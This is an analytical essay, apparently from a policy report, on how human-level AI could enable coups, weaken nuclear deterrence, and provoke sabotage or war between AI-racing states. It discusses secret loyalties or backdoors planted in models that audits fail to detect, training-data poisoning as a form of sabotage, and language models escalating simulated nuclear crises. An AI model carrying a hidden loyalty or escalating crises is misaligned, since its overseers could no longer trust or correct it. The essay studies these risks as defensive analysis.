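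A dictator with a thousand simple drones would still need people to plan operations, choose targets and keep the force supplied, and any of them might refuse or warn the opposition. Human-level AI could do much of the officers' work. It would be less help with repairing engines and delivering fuel, so mechanics and drivers would still have some power to resist.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, extend the argument to democracies. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI. These people could make AI systems loyal to themselves, plant a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, or keep the most dangerous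 abilities for a small group.

The first two dangers don't require superhuman ability. A force that could plan and fight as well as ordinary officers might be enough to seize a capital. Copying makes the danger greater, because somebody who tampered with a model before the army installed it would corrupt every copy at once, while a human plotter has to recruit officers one at a time, and each one might talk.

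However, a system that misreads its situation or uses means its commanders don't want could wreck a coup as easily as a lawful operation. Human armies are no guarantee against coups either, since soldiers have carried out most of them. The risk of a coup would be highest if AI became dependable enough to run an operation before anyone could check whose orders it would ultimately follow.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most advanced systems, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Audits may be the least reliable of these measures. Anthropic examined its training data to find out why Mythos 5 misread evidence and could not identify a single cause, even though it knew which behaviour to look for. An auditor searching for a secret loyalty might not know what would trigger it.

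Using several suppliers protects better against tampering, because an insider at one company can't easily corrupt another company's model. It would do little to stop a head of government who already lawfully commands all the systems from ordering them to arrest the legislature. The models themselves would have to refuse that order, and no single official could have the power to switch that refusal off.

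## Could it undermine nuclear deterrence?

Human-level AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, but it probably would not give any country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to defeat its second-strike force, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. AI might help by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, disabling the links that carry warnings and launch orders, or improving missile defence enough to stop nearly every remaining missile.

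Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether human-level AI undermines nuclear deterrence matters more than which country builds it first. A country that lost the race but kept its second-strike force could still deter an invasion. It would lose influence abroad, because it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a distant proxy conflict. But if one country could disarm all the others, it could demand tribute from them or annex their territory.

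Goldstein and Salib are undecided about which outcome is more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose prediction they discuss, is much more confident. He expects superintelligent AI to use better sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

### Finding, disconnecting and intercepting

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Goldstein and Salib point out that physics limits how much information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, therefore considers satellite detection. In some conditions, radar can detect from space the surface wake of a moving submarine. Lasers could reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both methods locate a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones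 would then have to follow each one.

The same radar satellites could track mobile missile launchers, which are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. A surprise attack might not need to track them, because Russia and China keep their launchers at their bases in peacetime, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument.

An attack on command links would try to stop a launch order from arriving, or to blind the warning sensors so that nobody gave the order in time. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack the warning systems outright, but could use software flaws found by AI to confuse or delay them. A short delay might be enough, since a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Goldstein and Salib point out that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order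 an American launch, so assassinating the president could leave the country briefly unable to respond.

Missile defence is a long way from stopping a large attack. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at every incoming warhead, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one but would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and one submarine can carry many more. Pimpale imagines a much larger system, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

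### Whether AI could make it affordable

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors must spend ten times as much to keep up. AI could reverse this for a country with a large lead in AI by doing most of the engineering, paperwork and test analysis. Its rival would still pay the old price for each new missile or submarine.

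Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor in his example down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. But he illustrates the reversal with a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration takes 21 or 22 percent, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent goes mostly on building and launching rockets. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they were. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs by 68 to 80 percent.

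Some production costs do include engineering work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, which the maker has to recover from few sales. But if 100,000 interceptors were built, research would be a small part of each one's price even without AI. Materials, fuel, assembly and launch would make up most of the rest.

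Time may give an attacker a better opportunity than money would. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen to the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines if undersea sensing made a century's worth of progress in ten years. Before the last submarine was first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

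Even a century of research might not make it possible to detect a signal too faint to separate from the surrounding sea, and it would also produce better ways to hide submarines. But a navy can't easily rebuild a submarine's hull every few years, whereas its rival can keep launching better satellites and drones. Rapid improvement in sensing therefore favours the searching side, at least until the other side can replace its submarines or put its weapons somewhere else.

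### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike. He first objects to crediting AI with any ability that the laws of physics allow, because no defence can satisfy someone who argues that way. For example, he admits he would have no answer if AI could brainwash the officers who control the missiles, but he is not sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

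His main argument is about the complexity of an attack, which would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned. Automating the people's tasks would only add hardware and software that could fail.

Nobody could fully rehearse a disarming strike. An air traffic system can improve through years of daily use, but a strike happens once, against an enemy trying to survive. AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions never tested in a real event. Fearon concludes that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, and few leaders would risk their cities on an unreliable estimate.

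The defender can also become harder to predict, for instance by choosing submarines' patrol routes at random. Decoys add false targets at low cost. Fearon reports that his co-author Andrew Lim suggested that countries worried about submarines becoming easy to find at sea could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy navy.

Cutting command links would usually give the attacker only a temporary advantage. The defender could repair the links and retaliate, unless the attacker destroyed its weapons or overthrew its government first. Sabotaging the weapons might do longer-lasting damage. To counter both threats, Fearon proposes that states disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

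Missile defence is also difficult because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by ordinary missile. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and so can weapons placed briefly in orbit. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance. Fearon compares this to the drug trade, which delivers huge volumes despite great efforts to stop it.

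These arguments make a guaranteed disarming strike look very unlikely, but they have gaps. An attacker can't rehearse the whole strike, but it can practise one of the hardest parts, which is tracking submarines. A navy could follow every enemy submarine for years and record how often it lost track of one. Several of Fearon's remedies would also be dangerous. A nuclear device hidden in a foreign city might deter an attack, but only if the other government suspected it was there, and its discovery could start a war.

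Fearon also assumes that the defender will react in time. Pimpale replies that a country far behind in AI would pay more for each countermeasure than its rival paid to defeat it. That matters less for the cheapest countermeasures, such as parking a submarine in a lake or choosing a route at random, which a country can use without outspending its rival.

### Fifty targets

A simple calculation shows how hard a disarming strike would be. Suppose a country has 50 nuclear targets, such as submarines, mobile launchers and bomber bases, and any one that survived could destroy several cities. If attacks on different targets succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 50 is the product of the chances of destroying each one, as with the 20 networks in a first cyber strike.

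| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | About 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | About 95% | 0.05 |

A weapon that works 95 percent of the time would be excellent in a conventional war, but here it would fail to disarm the enemy more than nine times out of ten. Even if it worked 99.9 percent of the time, the attacker would face about a one in 20 chance of retaliation.

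The answer changes if the attacks depend on the same equipment. Pimpale's plan uses one group of radar satellites to find both submarines and launchers. Suppose those satellites have a 95 percent chance of working as designed. If they work, the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target, and if they don't, almost all the targets survive. The average chance of destroying each target is still about 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8 percent to about 90 percent. The attacker also faces a 5 percent chance that nearly the whole enemy force survives and fires back.

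Shared equipment therefore makes a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. It also makes the odds harder to judge, because a flaw in the satellites' software might go unnoticed in peacetime and appear only when the enemy began jamming them.

One advance in sensing can have an even larger effect. Suppose 40 of the targets are on land, and the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. The other ten are submarines, and it has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each. Its chance of destroying all 50 targets is about one in a thousand. If a new sensor raised its chance against each submarine to 99 percent, its chance of destroying all 50 would rise to 87 percent. One discovery could thus make a secure country vulnerable, even though most of its force was no easier to attack than before.

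The defender can reverse much of that change just as abruptly. If it hid one more weapon where the new sensor could not detect it, and the attacker had an even chance of destroying that weapon, the attacker's overall chance would fall from 87 to about 43 percent. This supports Fearon's emphasis on variety, because ten more submarines of the same kind would help the defender less than one weapon that the attacker had to find in a completely different way.

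Missile defence helps the attacker because the strike no longer has to destroy every target. Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives, but Pimpale is right that they work together. The attacker in the earlier example had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each target. If each surviving target launched four warheads and the defence stopped 99 percent of them, the chance that none got through would be about 91 percent, compared with 8 percent without the defence. With the 55 percent interception rate that Pimpale gives for today's interceptors, the chance would be only about 10 percent. Stopping 99 percent of warheads despite decoys and hypersonic missiles would be an extraordinary achievement, but the defence would face only the warheads that survived the strike.

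### Geist on sensors and missing knowledge

Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. By Fearon's account, Geist argues that results in computer science make it certain that AI will never combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, perhaps not even with quantum computers. In a radio interview published by KBIA (2023), Geist said that a more powerful computer cannot replace missing knowledge.

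The first computing problem is matching the launchers seen on one satellite pass with those seen on the next. If each pass shows ten identical launchers, there are 3,628,800 ways to match them across two passes and about 13 trillion ways across three. Computers can find the best match between two passes quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that always works for three or more.

The difficulty of tracking mobile launchers depends on how often satellites photograph them. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 60 kilometres after an hour, so its track may cross several others. After one minute it can have moved only one kilometre. If the launchers are 20 kilometres apart, each one has only one plausible match in the previous image, and an ordinary computer can find it. An attacker with enough satellites could avoid most of the hard cases without solving the general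 problem.

The defender can try to bring the hard cases back. Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights its idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI that confuses an enemy's sensors. If every launcher travelled with nine convincing decoys, 50 launchers would become 500 possible targets. But an attacker with enough warheads to hit all 500 might not need to tell them apart. The contest would then depend on the price of decoys and warheads, as Pimpale says, rather than on computing power.

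Geist's point about missing knowledge is harder to answer. It is a good reason not to expect a better model to expose hidden forces by itself, but it limits only what AI can do with existing data. Pruet's team is worried about AI inventing new sensors, and Geist doesn't show that forces will stay hidden if AI also speeds up research on radar, lasers and underwater drones.

### Encrypted links and codes on paper

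Fearon says he would be surprised if states had no clever way to make their command links impenetrable, and suggests combining strong encryption with random codes on paper. He says he doesn't know how much nuclear forces depend on encrypted radio, though submarines and some mobile launchers need some kind of signal.

The encryption half of that answer has looked weaker since December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

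Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reported that a British official had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The official saw no immediate threat and expected the danger to remain "the domain of national security". AI had already found other weaknesses that year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one key. The attack did not affect the full version that people use.

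Nothing in the companies' statement suggests that anyone can read or forge nuclear orders. The US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, but Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the methods it told them to remove are not approved for national security systems. The newer standards rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them.

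Even so, Fearon should be less confident about encryption than he was in 2025. Most encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to break it, and AI has now found flaws that human experts had missed. The two American companies warned their government, but another country might keep such a discovery secret and use it to read a link that the defender still trusted.

Random codes on paper do not have this weakness. Suppose an order is 471, and the next unused line in a printed table is 859. The sender adds each pair of digits and drops the tens, which gives 220. The receiver, who has the same table, subtracts 859 digit by digit, adding ten whenever a result is negative, and gets 471. Someone who intercepts 220 learns nothing about the order, because every three-digit number is equally likely. If the line in the table had been 331, the same signal would have meant 999.

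No advance in mathematics can break this method, because the intercepted signal contains no pattern that would reveal the order. This holds only if the digits are truly random, as numerous as those in the message, and never reused. The table can also hold secret codes that prove an order is genuine. If each order needs its own random ten-digit code, a forger has one chance in 10 billion of guessing it.

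Paper codes have other weaknesses. A spy can copy the code table, and a code can't get an order through if the enemy has jammed the radio or destroyed the transmitter. Paper codes are also useless for warning satellites, which send far too much data to encode by hand. They can therefore protect a short launch order much better than they can protect the information leaders would use to decide whether to give it.

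### AI inside nuclear command

States may also put AI into their own nuclear systems. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that this could bring benefits and risks, and called for nuclear powers to agree on human control. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was giving priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also saw modest progress on pledges to keep people in charge of the use of nuclear weapons.

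Work on nuclear AI has continued in some areas, including the cybersecurity of command systems. This is one of the safer uses because an AI that looks for intruders does not have to decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. It can also make the second-strike force more secure by finding flaws before an enemy does. But it needs access to the system it protects, so an enemy who corrupted it could do serious damage.

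Advice about escalation is harder to classify. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises could escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. This distinction is sensible as long as the studies take place in peacetime and officers can check them. It would be harder to maintain in a crisis, when a president might have ten minutes to decide and the model's analysis might be the only one finished. Language models have readily used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, which is a reason for caution even in peacetime studies.

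AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted people from more realistic threats. That fits what Scharre and Depp found at the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's priorities could change if it lost confidence in its submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A government can wait for people to check a warning if it trusts its forces to survive, but it has a reason to automate if it expects to lose them within minutes.

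Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government that feared assassination might give more officers the power to launch, or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. A weaker state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, because enough explosions could damage the climate worldwide and no missile defence could prevent them. Each step would make a disarming strike less attractive, but an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

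### Erosion without a disarming strike

AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without ever making a disarming strike possible. Geist accepts this, arguing in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Fearon also expects states to respond to any loss of security with new weapons and postures that carry their own dangers. Despite their disagreement about disarming strikes, Geist, Fearon and Pimpale hold similar views on this point. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning well before anyone completes a system that could disarm them.

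The competition over mobile missiles began before human-level AI was a serious prospect. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing spending on finding such missiles. It warned that this would lead to arms races, because a country can make up for better tracking of its missiles by building more weapons. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reported that by September 2026 all three were upgrading their arsenals to close what they saw as gaps in deterrence. Those upgrades have many causes, so they are not evidence that AI has already started a build-up.

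A modest improvement in tracking could justify a large build-up. A country with 50 launchers that expects one in five to survive an attack would have ten left. If a rival's better sensors cut the survival rate to one in 20, the country would need 200 launchers to keep ten. The rival would see a force four times as large and might not believe it was meant only to restore the old balance. The rival could respond with more warheads and satellites, which would reduce the survival rate again.

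Launching on warning is cheaper and quicker than building 150 launchers, but it leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, and leaders mistake it for a real attack 2 percent of the time if they have half an hour to check it, but 10 percent of the time if they have ten minutes. The shorter time would raise the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years from about 6 percent to about 27 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a country trying to avoid a small risk of losing its weapons could accept a larger risk of launching them by mistake.

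Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely, even by a leader who believes AI has improved the odds of success. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire. A government might build tracking satellites and interceptors only to gain bargaining power, but its rival could not be sure of that. If the rival sent its launchers out of their bases and prepared to fire on warning, the first government would see the same movements it would expect before an attack.

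## Could the race to build it start a war?

The race to build human-level AI could start a war, although a large, deliberate attack by the United States or China on the other's AI industry looks unlikely. Covert sabotage is more likely, and it could escalate. The motive for either would be to wreck a rival's AI project before it could give the rival a decisive lead.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that an attacker could hit data centres, chip factories or power lines, corrupt the models, or threaten the researchers and investors behind them. He lists methods including missiles, hacking, bribery and assassination.

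### When an attack looks worthwhile

In a simple model, an attack looks worthwhile when s × q × L is greater than C. Here q is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the rival will gain a decisive lead, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent this. L is what the attacker would lose if the rival gained that lead, and C is what the attacker would lose by attacking.

Suppose leaders put q at 0.3, L at 100 and s at 0.5. The product is 15, so an attack that brings losses of 10 looks worthwhile. If new intelligence leads them to halve q to 0.15, the product falls to 7.5 and the same attack no longer looks worthwhile, even though the rival's project may not have changed. At the higher estimate, the leaders still see a 70 percent chance that the rival would never have gained the lead they fear.

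Even if human-level AI never makes a disarming strike possible, a government could still attack in the mistaken belief that it will. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of human-level AI. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

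Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do in war. He admits that Washington has little control over this, because AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous effects. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma, in which warning policymakers about very powerful AI could make them more willing to attack a rival's project. Keeping them ignorant would also be risky, because they might then learn of a breakthrough during a crisis.

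The condition leaves out a worried government's other options. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach human-level AI first, then copy their work and apply it better. China would need spies inside American laboratories to do this, and sabotage would damage the work it was trying to copy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries able to wreck one another's AI projects can deter one another from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

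They are concerned mainly with superintelligence, and they argue that a country has two reasons to stop a rival from building it. The rival could use the system to dominate every other country, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including itself. A government that doubts its rival can control the system therefore has as much reason to intervene as one that fears the rival will succeed.

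Sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Insiders or hackers might then tamper with the training data to make the finished model mediocre. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be to fire missiles at the building, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The last would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

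They expect the threat to work because AI projects are hard to protect. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack it during construction.

To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to put large data centres far from cities. They also want an understanding, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, that nobody will try to make data centres invulnerable. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

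### Four weaknesses in the proposal

A government has to know when to carry out its threat. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project can become more dangerous through many small steps. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give China an obvious moment to intervene. The best reply, also Delaney's, is that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this uncertainty makes it more cautious.

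The comparison is weaker than it looks. Both sides can see an aircraft on radar, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's AI progress than the deterrence proposal assumes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

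It may also be unclear who attacked, or whether anyone did. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often have unpredictable results, which makes sabotage easier to hide. This also makes deterrence harder, because a company that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't take it as a warning from its rival. A company might also blame a genuine fault on a foreign government and persuade its own government to retaliate.

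The number of targets is a third difficulty. Mazarr, of RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. The share of chips an attacker must destroy depends on how long a delay it needs. If the leading country doubles its computing power every year, destroying a tenth of its chips would set it back less than two months, and a six-month delay would require destroying about 29 percent. The victim would probably still have its researchers, its methods and copies of its models.

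The greatest danger is escalation. Suppose leaders count an act of sabotage as a loss of 2 and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If they see a 1 percent chance that the sabotage will lead to nuclear war, the expected loss is 12, which is below the threshold of 15, so the attack still looks worthwhile. At 2 percent the expected loss is 22 and the attack no longer looks worthwhile, but nobody could estimate the chance accurately enough to tell 1 percent from 2.

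Australia's Lowy Institute attacks the comparison with nuclear weapons more directly in *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026). It argues that leaders in a winner-takes-all race may regard the loss of sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the fear of destruction no longer restrains them. In the example above, leaders who thought losing the race exactly as bad as nuclear war would accept almost a 15 percent chance of nuclear war to avoid losing. But this argument depends on the race being winner-takes-all, and a country that kept a secure second-strike force could come second and still deter an invasion.

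Mazarr adds that the proposal reverses what kept the Cold War stable. Neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had to rush to attack. Under mutual sabotage, each rival would have to be ready to strike first at any time.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025). They argued that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. This is a reasonable defence of clear communication and remote data centres, which would limit the damage whatever governments planned, but a weaker one of deliberately leaving projects exposed to sabotage.

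Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American work by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that sabotage works as intended and about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They are one analyst's guesses, and a refusal to back down need not mean war, but they show that the strategy could carry a large risk even if it had a fair chance of success.

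### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack into three strategies. Each affects a different part of the condition and can interfere with the others.

| Strategy | Example | Effect on the attacker's calculation | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Hidden sites, spare data centres, tighter security | Lowers s, the chance that an attack works | A country that makes itself invulnerable may alarm its rival |
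| Threaten | A promise to retaliate | Raises C, the cost of attacking | Forces that can retaliate can often strike first too |
| Reassure | Openness, shared technology, promises of restraint | Lowers q or L, the feared lead and the loss it would bring | Openness and shared technology can help a rival attack |

Protection alone may not deter low-cost attacks. If defences cut the chance of success to 1 percent, the product in the earlier example falls from 15 to 0.3, but a cyberattack that costs 0.1 still looks worthwhile. An attacker can also target the least protected part of the industry. The defender pays for security in advance, and some security measures slow the research they are meant to protect.

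To deter an attack on its AI projects, the leading country would have to threaten more than retaliation in kind, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's. A much larger threat is harder to believe, especially if the attack is small and kills nobody. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur might expect to stay hidden. The attacks that are easiest to hide will often do less damage, which limits their appeal.

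Reassurance depends on trust, which Washington and Beijing mostly lack. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because a country with a decisive lead could ignore the pressure that normally makes governments keep their promises. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

Some measures avoid these conflicts. Backup data centres threaten nobody, and better ways to identify a saboteur make false accusations less likely and retaliation more credible. Governments could start with these measures even if they agreed on nothing else.

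### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks a faster race could be safer if it were also more open. In her chapter of a collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before human-level AI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. Progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing centres, so it can't be counted the way missiles can. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for similar crises.

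Kreps also expects human-level AI, once it exists, to help governments avoid war. It could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and governments that used similar simulations might come to share expectations about what would lead to war. She concedes that they could also all make the same mistake. This risk is important because language models have readily escalated simulated nuclear crises.

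In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. Security has suffered too, and leading companies were still years away from reliably keeping out the most capable government hackers.

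Haste could lead to war in two ways. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. He also warns that a government might think it had only weeks to stop a rival. A single new model could change the perceived balance in AI almost overnight, whereas Cold War leaders had years to develop deterrence, hotlines and arms talks.

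Their disagreement depends on whether racing would raise the yearly risk of an attack enough to outweigh the shorter period of danger. Suppose that period would last ten years at a moderate pace, with a 1 percent chance of an attack each year. The total risk would be nearly 10 percent. A race that shortened the period to three years would reduce the total to about 3 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same, but would increase it to more than 11 percent if the yearly risk rose to 4 percent. The two paths are about equally risky when the yearly risk during the race is 3.3 percent.

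Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, and there is little reason to expect faster development to produce it. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but she admits that a country with a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. Brundage also wants outside checks on AI projects. If openness rather than speed makes the period safer, governments could pursue openness without speeding up.

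### The case against racing

Those who want to race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this reasoning and reject it because they argue that racing increases several dangers that threaten the winner too, including loss of control and preventive war. The table gives their scores for the simple version of the dilemma. The last column subtracts 1.5 points whenever either side races, to illustrate how these dangers could change the choice.

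| A country | Its rival | Country's score in the simple race | Score with added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0.5 |

In the simple race, a country always scores higher by racing. With the added danger, it scores higher by holding back if its rival holds back, but it should still race if its rival races. On these numbers, holding back makes sense only if the country is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will do the same. That requires a lot of trust, so the argument against racing also supports giving countries a way to see whether their rivals are holding back.

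Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country can influence its rival's choice, and that assuming the rival will race may cause it to race. Their conclusion is less secure if the danger is small. If racing lowered everyone's score by only half a point, the country would score 3.5 by racing alone, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

Other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), have tried to plan for a race whose speed nobody controls. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, takes its name from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whichever country is ahead, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter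 a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

This strategy would give both sides less reason to attack. China would have less chance of stopping a resilient American industry by force. If the United States could also withstand a Chinese lead, it would have less reason to attack China's projects. The strategy does much less to calm Chinese fears of an American lead, and it requires the Pentagon to prepare for weapons that nobody has yet designed. Mazarr's similar proposal addresses part of China's fears by adding formal promises not to attack a rival's AI development.

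### How likely is an attack?

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel during the twelve days of fighting.

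None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, so the attackers could expect some retaliation but not the destruction of their cities. When the possible target was a larger power, governments held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons.

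The attacks also had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq responded to the 1981 raid with a larger, secret programme, and Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet. An AI project should be harder to stop than a reactor, because its owners can copy the model to another site.

This record suggests that an open attack between the United States and China is unlikely, since both have nuclear weapons and large AI industries. Sabotage is more worrying, because Stuxnet caused physical damage without starting a war and a government might hope to repeat that. The record may understate the motive to stop a rival. A country that built its first nuclear weapon became harder to invade but did not gain the power to disarm everyone else. Leaders who believed that AI would bring such power might take risks that earlier leaders refused.

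A data centre in a country without nuclear weapons could be a more tempting target. Brundage notes that one country may already run computers in another. An attacker might hope, perhaps wrongly, that the owner would not risk nuclear war over a building abroad.

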